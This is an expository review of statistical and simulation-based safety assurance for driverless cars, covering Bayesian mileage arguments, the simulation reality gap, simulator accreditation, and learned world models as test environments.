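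Here, 95% confidence means that a car with a death rate above p would have had at most a 5% chance of a record with no deaths. It does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safe. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, a distribution of beliefs about the death rate before the test. When the test records no deaths, the result depends heavily on the prior, and engineers can rarely justify a complete one.

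### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini, Zhao, Bishop, Povyakalo and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car has met its engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the death rate is at or below the goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. With no deaths in n miles, the worst prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. The confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

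C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues take p as the human rate and set ε a hundred times lower. If θ is 0.9, the odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. This takes

n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of the classical requirement, and the reduction comes from the prior belief. If θ is 0.1, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that θ could come from a simple, verified backup system, the record of similar designs, or simulation. If much of the 90% prior confidence came from a simulator that is wrong, 69 million miles are too few. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

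Zhao and colleagues also assume that no car could have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. With that assumption, a single death raises the total mileage required from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. The increase is this large because, in the worst case, a car that meets the goal is so close to perfect that even one death would be extremely unlikely, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

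*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method as a way to support failure-rate claims in a safety case. It notes that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

### Carrying confidence over to a changed system

A new software version or a new city raises the question of how much of the old record still counts. Zhao and colleagues add one more belief to the calculation, the confidence φ that the new version or city is no worse than the old one. After 69 million miles without a death in the old setting, the further miles needed in the new one are:

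| Confidence that the new setting is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt requires 19 million miles of driving. The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles that the original car needed, because the assessor had strong direct evidence that the original met its goal but has only a comparison with the original as evidence for the new car. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, the method gives no confidence.

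Unless φ is 100%, extending the old version's record helps only up to a point. Beyond that, additional old miles increase the testing that the new version needs, because a very long run without a death is consistent with the old version having been exceptionally safe and the new one being worse. This odd result follows from always taking the worst prior that the assessor's beliefs allow.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider the same car in the same city, in winter and then in summer. In their invented example, the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 scenarios is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises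 it to about 0.899, as much as roughly 120 extra summer scenarios would, but further winter data add very little.

Weather statistics can help to justify the confidence φ when only the season changes. φ is harder to justify when a neural network has been retrained, because the network may improve on average but get worse in fog, so the confidence has to come largely from release testing.

### Extending operation in stages

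Since nobody can drive hundreds of millions of test miles before launch, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a staged roll-out, in which the operator starts on a small scale and expands as safe operation justifies it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes the same argument for aircraft. A fleet may eventually fly 100 million times or more, but certification tests might cover only 1,000 flights. With a staged roll-out, the initial claim needs to cover only the first six months and the few aircraft in service by then.

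A simplified calculation shows how the stages work. Suppose an operator is 90% confident that its car has no fault that could kill, and nothing is known about the death rate if it does. Before any driving, the chance of completing any future period without a death is at least 90%. After a million miles without a death, the worst-case chance of completing another million without one is 97.4%, compared with 92.7% for another ten million. The record therefore supports another stage of similar size much better than a tenfold expansion.

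The argument does not remove the original 10% doubt. If that doubt is justified, the operator may find out when somebody dies, and the small fleet only limits how many people are exposed before then.

### Independence, stability and reliable records

The preceding calculations treat each mile or decision as an independent trial, but a week of dry weather may give a fleet thousands of nearly identical trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a nuclear protection system and finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long test if its runs are correlated. The companion work, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, models this dependence using the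 probability that a run fails given that the previous run failed.

Doubt about independence can mean that a longer failure-free record lowers confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. They calculate the worst-case confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, this confidence rises at first with each failure-free decision but eventually falls towards zero. A very long perfect run could come from a good monitor or from a poor one in persistently easy conditions. More miles on the same quiet roads do little to show which it is, but evidence from varied conditions would help.

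The failure rate must also stay stable while the data accumulate. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the environment. These periods are short for a fleet that changes its software often. If Strigini's 100 vehicles received a new version every six weeks, each version would cover about 2.5 million miles, less than 1% of the 275 million. Any confidence beyond what those miles support has to come from the argument that the new version is no worse than the previous one.

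Undetected failures make the risk estimate too low. If an operator detects only 60% of failures, a clean record that seems to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 supports only a rate below 1 in 600. This is a bigger problem when operators estimate risk from more common events instead of deaths, because events such as missed pedestrians are easier to overlook.

Records may also show that the monitor failed without showing whether it braked needlessly or failed to react to a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that ignoring the type of failure can make a supposedly conservative result far too optimistic. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who ignores the type needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions, while one who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion. If the assessor cannot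 rule out that a good monitor would practically never make that particular mistake, no number of further correct decisions is enough. When the log does not record the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

Even with a detailed log, analysts must judge which decisions were failures. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. To assess this, analysts must reconstruct what the car and the people around it would have done if the monitor had not braked, often with a simulator. Salako and Muhammad warn that such reconstructions depend on the model used, and their own calculations do not account for errors in the resulting labels.

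## How engineered simulation differs from the observed world

Engineers mainly use simulators before deployment, for situations that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage with real pedestrians. They also use them because software is released frequently. A simulator can run the same 10,000 cut-ins on every version, whereas no fleet can drive 275 million miles again for each one. Reconstructing near misses is a small part of what simulators do for a safety case.

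Simulation tests the car in a model of the world it will drive in. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated result and the corresponding real-world result. It matters most to a safety case when it changes whether a test passes or fails.

### What an engineered simulator assumes

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving test into six components. An engineered simulator either models each one or leaves it out. The differences in the last column are examples.

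| Component | What the simulator models | How reality may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road layout, markings, weather | Worn markings, spray from a wet road |
| Actors | Movements of other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians | A driver brakes unusually late |
| Perception | What the cameras, radar and lidar record | Glare, noise, dirt on the lens |
| Localisation | The car's estimate of its own position | Weak satellite signals between tall buildings |
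| Actuation | Response to steering, throttle and brakes | Worn brakes, cold tyres |
| Control hardware | The computer that runs the driving software | Delays between an image and a command |

Many researchers leave components out of their simulations. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap and found that 105 did not model localisation, 99 left out actuation and 92 left out the control hardware. These omissions are reasonable in a study that only compares images, but in a test of the whole car they can amount to assuming that the car always knows where it is and responds instantly.

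Engineers can also replace parts of the model with their real counterparts. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs in a fully simulated world. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses a real vehicle on a track but feeds it simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the vehicle's sensors record the track, and software adds virtual objects to the recordings as the vehicle drives.

### False confidence and false alarms

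A test that passes in simulation but fails in reality creates false confidence. A test that fails in simulation but passes in reality is a false alarm. To count both errors, engineers have to run the same tests in both worlds. Suppose they run 200 paired tests, with these invented results:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 | 191 | 195 |
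| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

Simulation and reality agree in 195 of the 200 tests (97.5%), but because failures are rare, a useless simulator that reported a pass for every test would agree in 192. The error rates for simulated passes and simulated failures are more informative when taken separately. Of the 195 simulated passes, 4 (about 2%) fail in reality, and of the 5 simulated failures, 1 (20%) is spurious.

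The simulator also misses half of the eight real failures. If every failure caused harm, engineers who relied on the simulation would estimate P(harm | s) as 5 in 200, while the physical tests give 8 in 200. This term in the risk sum would be more than a third too low.

Even 200 pairs leave these error rates uncertain. The 95% range for simulated passes that fail in reality is roughly 0.6% to 5%. With only five simulated failures, the range for false alarms runs from below 1% to about 70%. The rates also depend on which tests are chosen, since tests near the limit of the car's abilities will probably produce more disagreements than easy ones.

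A false alarm wastes engineers' time on a defect that the car does not have, and it may lead them to reject a good release. False confidence leaves a dangerous defect in the car. Developers can reduce false confidence by setting a stricter pass mark in simulation, but this causes more false alarms, so Lambertenghi and colleagues want them to report both rates.

### The same test in two simulators

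Checking a simulator's results against a second simulator is cheaper than checking them against a physical car. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that tested PeVi, a system that uses a camera to warn drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to find collisions and near misses, and it produced 400 such scenarios in each simulator. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios.

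Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator. Only 78 of the 229 failures from PreScan (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, whereas 212 of the 236 from Pro-SiVIC (90%) recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the 151 PreScan cases that did not recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, so the simulators produced different motion as well as different detection results. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. The only diagnosis consistent across both simulators was that PeVi is likely to fail when the car drives at 72 km/h or more.

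More recent systems show similar disagreement. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On average, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator held across simulators. Their method, MultiSim, tests each road in more than one simulator while searching for failures, and favours roads on which the car fails in each of them. This raised the share to 70%.

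Agreement between simulators helps filter out the quirks of any one of them, but it does not establish that a failure is real. Two simulators can share a mistake, such as brakes that respond without delay. Searching only for failures common to all the simulators is meant to reduce false alarms, but it may make false confidence worse, because it discards a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

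### Simulated and physical cars

Researchers often compare simulation with reality using small cars, which are cheap and can crash safely. In *Mind the Gap!*, which predates the current generation of driving systems, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with a simulated copy on the same 11-metre track. They added noise, blur, fog and other effects to the camera images and ran 642 laps, half in simulation and half in the real world.

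With disturbed images, similar numbers of laps failed in simulation (197 of 285) and on the physical track (206 of 285). Individual simulation results were less reliable, since 25 of the 86 tests that passed in simulation (29%) failed on the physical track. Deliberate attacks on the images, designed to make the network steer the wrong way, caused more failures in simulation (32 of 36 laps) than on the physical track (22 of 36).

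Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the track. They measured how uncertain the network was during each simulated lap and selected the tests with above-median uncertainty. Running only those tests would have avoided 44 of the 86 physical tests but missed 4 of the 25 failures.

The simulator may not have caused all the differences, because the researchers trained a separate network for each car, using images from that car's own world. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) avoided this problem by testing the same driving systems in both worlds. A small car drove around indoor tracks with obstacles. A modular system detected obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path and followed it. An end-to-end system used a single neural network, trained on real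 images, to turn camera images into driving commands.

| Test | Failures in reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

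With the difficult obstacles, the simulator overestimated the modular system's performance and underestimated the end-to-end system's. In the unfamiliar room, it overestimated the end-to-end system's performance. Because its errors went in both directions, engineers could not have corrected its results with a single safety margin.

To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs in both worlds, so the failures came from perception, and the clean simulated sensor data had hidden them. The simulated car also turned more sharply: under the same steering commands, the radius of its left turn was 0.81 metres (45%) smaller than the physical car's 1.79 metres. This error changed no verdict once the planner had the true positions, probably because the car kept correcting its path.

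The runs were few and the simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, though not necessarily of the same size, with full-sized cars and industrial simulators, but they did not test this.

### Why similar images do not establish similar driving

Engineers can judge a simulator by how closely its images resemble real ones, often using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. In the small-car experiment it was 0.21 for simulated images of obstacles and 0.93 for mixed-reality ones, and the mixed-reality tests also gave the same verdicts as the real-world tests. The more realistic images probably helped the end-to-end system, which had learned from real ones. But the score does not show how much similarity is enough or which differences affect the network. For example, a reflection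 that hides a lane marking may cover too few pixels to lower the score much.

Driving is also a closed loop, in which each command changes the next image. If a simulated car steers slightly differently, its camera records a different view from its new position, and the next command differs too. A fixed recording cannot show these effects because its images stay the same whatever the system does.

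Stocco and colleagues found that steering angles did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the simulated and real worlds, but the cars' positions in the lane did. Comparing steering angles alone would have made the simulator look accurate.

Some differences do not appear in images. If a simulator leaves out a 50-millisecond delay before the brakes respond, a real car braking from 60 km/h travels 0.8 metres further than the simulated one. The real car would still stop in time if the simulated car stops five metres short of a pedestrian, but it would hit the pedestrian if the simulated car stops only half a metre short.

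### What 235 studies measured

A safety case needs evidence about the whole chain from a discrepancy in the simulator to a change in driving to a different verdict. The mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that little is known about how often researchers have traced this chain. They began with 4,195 publications from a database search in May 2026, from which three reviewers selected 235 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2018 onwards, that measure or try to reduce the reality gap.

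Most of the studies (179, or 76%) aim to reduce the difference between simulation and reality, for example by using a more realistic sensor model or including a real vehicle in the test. Some validation or measurement appears in 222 studies (94%), and 132 compare simulation directly with reality.

Most of the measurements behind these figures are narrow. The reviewers considered four families of metrics, covering sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and only three used all four. Even those three may have reported each result separately, without showing that a sensor error changed the driving or that the change turned a pass into a failure. The reviewers did not extract enough information to count the studies that showed these effects, so the 94% is not evidence that simulated verdicts are usually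 right.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired tests that include the full table of passes and failures and separate routine scenarios from those near a pass mark. Some companies may already have such tables, which the mapping would have missed because it excluded unpublished industrial work. Outsiders would find it hard to compile them from the published research, because 188 of the 235 studies (80%) report no public code, data or other material.

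### Accepting a simulator for a stated purpose

Engineers can show that a simulator is accurate enough for a particular use, but not that it is realistic in every respect. They traditionally divide this work into verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the software correctly implements its models, for example that the simulated car follows the braking equation its designers chose. Validation checks whether those models match the real world closely enough for the intended use. Accreditation is the formal decision by someone with the authority to accept the simulator for that use.

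The intended use might be to test whether a traffic-jam pilot avoids a collision when another car cuts in at up to 60 km/h on a dry motorway. Before comparing results, the engineers would decide how far the simulated stopping distance may differ from the real one and how many of the tests passed in simulation may fail in reality. They would then run matching tests on a track, including some that nearly end in a collision. These tests must be separate from the data used to tune the simulator, since a simulator can match that data and still be wrong elsewhere. If the results stay within the limits, the accreditation covers cut-ins on dry roads, but not pedestrians or wet roads.

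Regulators and testing bodies increasingly use the term "credibility assessment" for a review of whether all the evidence about a simulator justifies relying on it for a given claim. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. The guidelines also recommend that developers justify any use of the simulator beyond the conditions in which they validated it.

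Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, combines checks of the simulator with physical tests. Its virtual-testing protocol allows idealised perception, which may be acceptable for assessing braking or steering. But idealised perception hid the modular system's failures in the small-car experiment, so such tests cannot support a claim that a car reliably detects obstacles.

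An accreditation can also become outdated. A simulator update may improve rainy scenes but make night scenes worse, and a retrained network may respond to a visual difference that the old one ignored. A dynamic safety case should therefore treat the simulator's accuracy as an assumption to monitor. An operator could regularly recreate a sample of recorded drives in the simulator and check whether the differences remain within accepted limits. Neural video simulators need the same monitoring, although they fail in other ways. Real runs can also help correct a simulated estimate if they match the simulated tests closely enough.

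### Situations missing from the simulator

Even a perfectly accurate simulator tests only the kinds of scenario that somebody has built into it. ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor cannot cope with low sun. It divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
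| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazardous scenario, they can improve the car or exclude the scenario from the ODD, but they have to discover an unknown one first.

Simulation suits area 2 because engineers can repeat a known hazardous scenario until the car handles it safely. The scenario then moves to area 1. False confidence leads engineers to move scenarios there by mistake. In the example of 200 paired tests, engineers who relied only on the simulator would have placed four hazardous scenarios in area 1, where they would have little reason to examine them again.

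A simulator can also uncover part of area 3. The search in the PeVi experiment could find a dangerous combination of speed and walking direction that no engineer had considered. But it varied only five numbers in a scene with one car and one pedestrian, so it could not have discovered cargo lying in the lane. Developers need road driving, incident reports and shadow-mode data to find situations of that kind.

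Recorded driving can put an upper bound on how often unlisted situations occur. If analysts review 100,000 hours of representative recordings and find no new hazardous situation, they can claim with 95% confidence that such situations occur at most three times per 100,000 hours, by the same 3/p rule that applies to driving without a death. That may still be too often. If each situation had a 2-in-1,000 chance of causing severe harm, like the cargo in the earlier example, they could add 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to the risk, twice the total calculated in that example for cut-ins and pedestrians. The bound also holds only if the sensors record every new situation and the analysts recognise it as hazardous.

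## Learned world models as test environments

A learned world model predicts how a scene changes in response to actions. It learns about road users, objects and weather from recordings, and it usually generates video. Developers of robots and driverless cars have started to run tests inside such models. For example, the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that the uses of GAIA-3, a driving model from the British company Wayve, include evaluating driving policies (the software that chooses a car's actions).

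Listing a use does not show that the results match real driving.

### From recordings to a verdict

Developers train the network on video and a log of actions, such as steering and braking. The network receives past images and the next action, and generates the images that should follow. Training adjusts its parameters until the generated images resemble the recorded ones.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) uses such a network to test policies that control robot arms. Each test starts from an image. The policy chooses an action, the network generates the next images, and the policy uses those images to choose again. This closed loop can run for hundreds of steps, so an early error in the images can affect everything that follows. GPT-4o, a model that interprets images and text, then judges from a sample of the images whether the robot completed its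 task. On recordings of a real robot, it recognised 81% of the successes.

A driving test needs a more exact verdict. An engineered simulator stores every vehicle's position and can calculate whether two vehicles touched, but in a generated video, software has to estimate positions from pixels. The estimator used in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) produced paths that were off by 0.77 metres on average even on real video, which is enough to confuse a near miss with a collision. Hybrid systems can avoid this problem by generating only part of the world. OmniDreams, for example, generates the sensor data while a simulator called AlpaSim handles traffic and physics.

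Scene reconstruction also starts from recordings, but it builds a three-dimensional copy of one recorded scene and shows it from new viewpoints. Engineers can compare the copy with the original recording, so Oefinger and colleagues regard its errors as largely a matter of appearance. A learned world model generates new events, so engineers have no recording to compare them with. Reconstruction loses some of this advantage when the tested car behaves differently from the recorded one. If the tested car brakes where the recorded car kept going, the recording does not show how the driver behind would have reacted.

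### Actions missing from the recordings

A learned world model estimates

p(next observation | current observation, action)

from the actions that human drivers took. A test then uses it to predict the results of actions that the driving policy takes, which may be quite different. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. Human drivers nearly always brake, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that carries on. If the tested policy fails to brake, the network has to extrapolate, and it might generate a pedestrian who steps back or fades out of the picture. The run would then end without a collision even though the policy had made a deadly mistake. Because drivers usually brake hard when something is in front of them, the network could also learn that hard braking causes obstacles, and generate one whenever the policy brakes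 hard.

Quevedo and colleagues measured a similar effect with robot arms. They ran a policy in both LIBERO, an engineered simulator, and a learned world model trained partly on that policy's runs. They then added random noise to the policy's actions, which made the actions unlike those in the training data.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned world model |
|---|---|---|
| Original (average of four task groups) | 67% | 42% |
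| Low noise | 9% | 50% |
| Medium noise | 6% | 28% |
| High noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the learned model ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it also scored the low-noise policy above the original, even though the original succeeded about seven times as often in LIBERO. The standard errors are around 15 percentage points, so the reversal may be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain an overestimate of 41 points. This error is dangerous for a safety case because the learned model overestimated exactly the policies that had become worse.

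A learned simulator that is accurate for one set of policies may not be accurate for the next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank a version that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. Retraining a driving policy could lead it to do either of these things.

### Five levels of admissibility

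Oefinger and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich, propose five levels of evidence for generative world models. A model must satisfy each level before moving to the next. The group adapted this approach from the way engineered simulators are accredited for a stated purpose.

| Level | What the developer may claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks plausible, which supports no safety claim | Scores for image quality and smooth motion |
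| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different scenes | Tests of whether the generated drive follows the commanded action |
| L2: envelope-declared | Results are valid within stated conditions and up to a stated length of run | A declared range of training conditions, checks of reactions against real behaviour, a limit on drift, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
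| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether the world model or the driving policy caused a failure | Recognisable signs of failure outside the declared range, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the declared range, good results in the model predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

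The results count as evidence of safety only at L4. The range declared at L2 resembles an operational design domain, but engineers cannot simply choose it, because it depends on what the training data covered. For example, a car might be permitted to drive on motorways at night even though the training recordings contain hardly any such driving.

Oefinger and colleagues derived the proposed levels from first principles and by analogy with older simulators, but have not yet tested whether the levels are sufficient or in the right order. They also note that no general method exists for the detection L2 requires, and that the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce.

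Their argument for a special standard is partly overstated. They say the gap between a generative model and reality cannot be measured, because no recording exists of the futures the model generates. But engineers can run the same policy in the model and in the real world and compare how often it fails, as L4 itself requires.

L4 may also be too weak, because a correlation can be high even if every estimate is wrong. The original robot policy succeeded in 91%, 72%, 56% and 47% of runs on the four groups of LIBERO tasks, and the learned world model's estimates were 69%, 56%, 28% and 16%. The correlation is 0.98, yet the estimates are 16 to 31 points too low. They are good enough to show which tasks are harder, but the risk sum depends on the actual value of P(harm | s), so a safety case would also need paired tests that count false confidence and false alarms.

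### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two openly available driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. Each model received a commanded path, and the estimator inferred the manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
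|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Manoeuvre matches the command | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Runs that end within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Time within the error band | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares statistical features of generated videos with those of real ones. Vista has the better score, so a developer who chose by video quality would pick the model that follows commands less well. Both models respond to commands, since they match the commanded manoeuvre more often than the 12.5% expected from random choice.

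The error band allows an average deviation of 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane. A car braking hard from 60 km/h takes about two seconds to stop, so Vista leaves the band before the car stops. The band is also lenient for a collision test because it allows the same error along the road as to the side. As the delayed-brakes example showed, an extra 0.8 metres can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. Both models were also poor at following commands to start or stop.

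The comparison shows that good video and accurate responses do not always occur together, but two models are too few to show how often this happens. The models also differ in design, training data and size, and the researchers generated Epona's videos themselves but took Vista's from an existing benchmark.

Oefinger and colleagues compared the generated paths with the commands, not with measurements of a real car given the same commands, so they did not show that either model predicts real outcomes. Their tests covered L0, L1 and the time limit in L2, but not the detection of unfamiliar inputs or any higher level.

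### Agreement with real robots

The best evidence on real outcomes comes from robotics. The published version of *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests started from single images of real robots, success rates in the learned world model correlated strongly with real ones. The model also preserved the ranking of policies across versions, sizes and stages of training. Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a third-party summary, gives the correlation as 0.78, which means that a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 61% of the variation in real success rates.

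*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reuses one of WorldGym's test suites. Three policies attempt 17 tasks from ten starting images each, and the real success rates come from an earlier publication. The comparison is therefore between overall rates for each task, so it cannot show how many runs that succeeded in the learned model would have failed on the robot.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a much higher correlation, 0.989, between the scores of eight general-purpose robot policies in generated runs and their scores on RoboArena, a real-world leaderboard. The 4,188 generated runs average about 520 per policy, so errors on single tasks can cancel out. Eight policies is a small sample, but the 95% range for the correlation is still roughly 0.94 to 0.998. This strongly supports using learned world models to rank robot policies.

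Evidence from these robot tests gives much weaker support to a claim about driverless cars. Robots fail at many of the test tasks, so a few hundred runs are enough to separate a good policy from a bad one. A driving policy may fail dangerously only once in 100,000 encounters, and two releases could differ only in those cases. How closely a learned model agrees with reality also depends on how developers build it. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares seven world models over more than 324,000 robot test runs and finds that reliability varies with the training data, the way the model represents actions, and its memory.

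### When a generated test counts as evidence

A learned world model can produce thousands of dangerous-looking runs, but some will be repeats and others will result from model errors. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide which runs count and when to stop testing. They distinguish between the conditions a tester requests, those that appear, and those for which there is valid evidence.

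A tester might request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night. If the model generates a daytime scene with only vehicles, the run does not count towards that request. If the car makes an emergency stop because the generated road has a gap in it, the run is an artefact. Ten occurrences of the same failure count as one kind of failure. If a tester requests 20 conditions, 16 appear, and 12 of those have valid evidence, valid coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Testing can stop when further runs add little coverage and reveal few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty range around the estimated failure rate is narrower than a limit the tester sets. Artefacts must also be rare, and no required condition may be missing.

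Cui and colleagues first tried WM-Cov on 1,219 events from TeraSim, a generative traffic simulator. Of these, 690 (57%) were artefacts, so a tester who counted every alarming event would have greatly overcounted real problems. When they chose 100 events purely to cover as many conditions as possible, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. When they used WM-Cov, they got 99 valid failures and no artefacts, and coverage was nearly the same.

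That success is less impressive than it looks because it depends largely on the labels, as WM-Cov's selection formula penalises events already labelled as artefacts. An audit of 141 events matched the artefact labels perfectly but reproduced only 41% of all labels exactly, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates.

Only one of the studies used a neural world model to generate its images. It ran on a platform called DriveArena. Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs with two driving policies and got 304 complete ones. Of the five-second runs, 174 of 180 were complete, but only 130 of 180 were complete for runs of 7.5 seconds. In one group of 15 runs, the driving policy never responded. A tester who counted only collisions might have recorded those runs as safe. The study was about how runs like these are counted, and it drew no conclusion about how safely either policy drives.

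The limit on uncertainty is an important part of the stopping rule. In one example, Cui and colleagues ended testing after 66 runs using a rule based only on coverage, new kinds of failure and the share of artefacts. But by the 3/p rule, even 66 runs without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 22. A tester can therefore have seen most kinds of failure in a scenario and still know little about how rare they are.

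Generated failures are also hard to reuse. The generated world reacts to the car, so a new version of the driving policy that brakes earlier will encounter different events. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend generating the scenario again for each policy. A developer who keeps only the old videos cannot use them as a fixed test for later releases.

### Formal verification with a generated camera

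Test runs always leave gaps between the situations tested. Formal verification tries to cover every starting condition within a range, but it needs a mathematical description of each part of the system, and no equation gives the image that a camera records of a complicated scene. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the camera with a small neural network that generates images from physical quantities such as distance and speed. They call it a deterministic world model because the same quantities always produce the same image. Ordinary equations of motion, not the network, predict how the scene changes.

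In the driving example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle 6 to 8 metres away. The verifier takes a small range of starting distances and speeds and calculates bounds on all the images that could result. It uses these to bound the brake commands, and then the next distances and speeds. It repeats this for 20 steps, or two seconds of driving. If everything within the bounds avoids a collision and ends close enough to the vehicle, the verifier certifies the whole range. If the bounds are too wide to decide, it splits the range and tries again. After 800 seconds of computing, the method had not reached a decision on 56% of the starting conditions.

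Geng and colleagues also found that accurate images were not enough to make the controller act as it would on the real images. In MountainCar, a simple control problem, they trained the network to reproduce both the pixels and the controller's reactions. The average error in the controller's actions fell from 0.248 to 0.018, although the image error rose slightly.

The certificates hold only for the system with the generated camera. In the driving example, the original camera was also simulated, in the engineered simulator CARLA, so a claim about a physical car would have to account for the differences between the generated images and CARLA's, and between CARLA's and a real camera's. Geng and colleagues leave transfer to a real system for later work, and expect their network to perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in light.

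### The value of rare scenes and scale

Learned world models are attractive because they can generate rare scenes easily and in large numbers. One request in the DriveArena study was for cyclists in fog at dawn. Such scenes are scarce in recordings, and Herd and colleagues' data included only 22 people in fog. A network trained on similar recordings would have just as few examples of how people move in those conditions, so it could generate convincing fog and still get the cyclist's behaviour wrong.

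Adding more runs has a similar limit, because it reduces chance variation but does not correct errors in the learned world. If the low-noise robot policy had completed a million runs in that world, its estimated success rate would probably have settled near 50%, with a very narrow margin of error, while its success rate in LIBERO remained about 9%.

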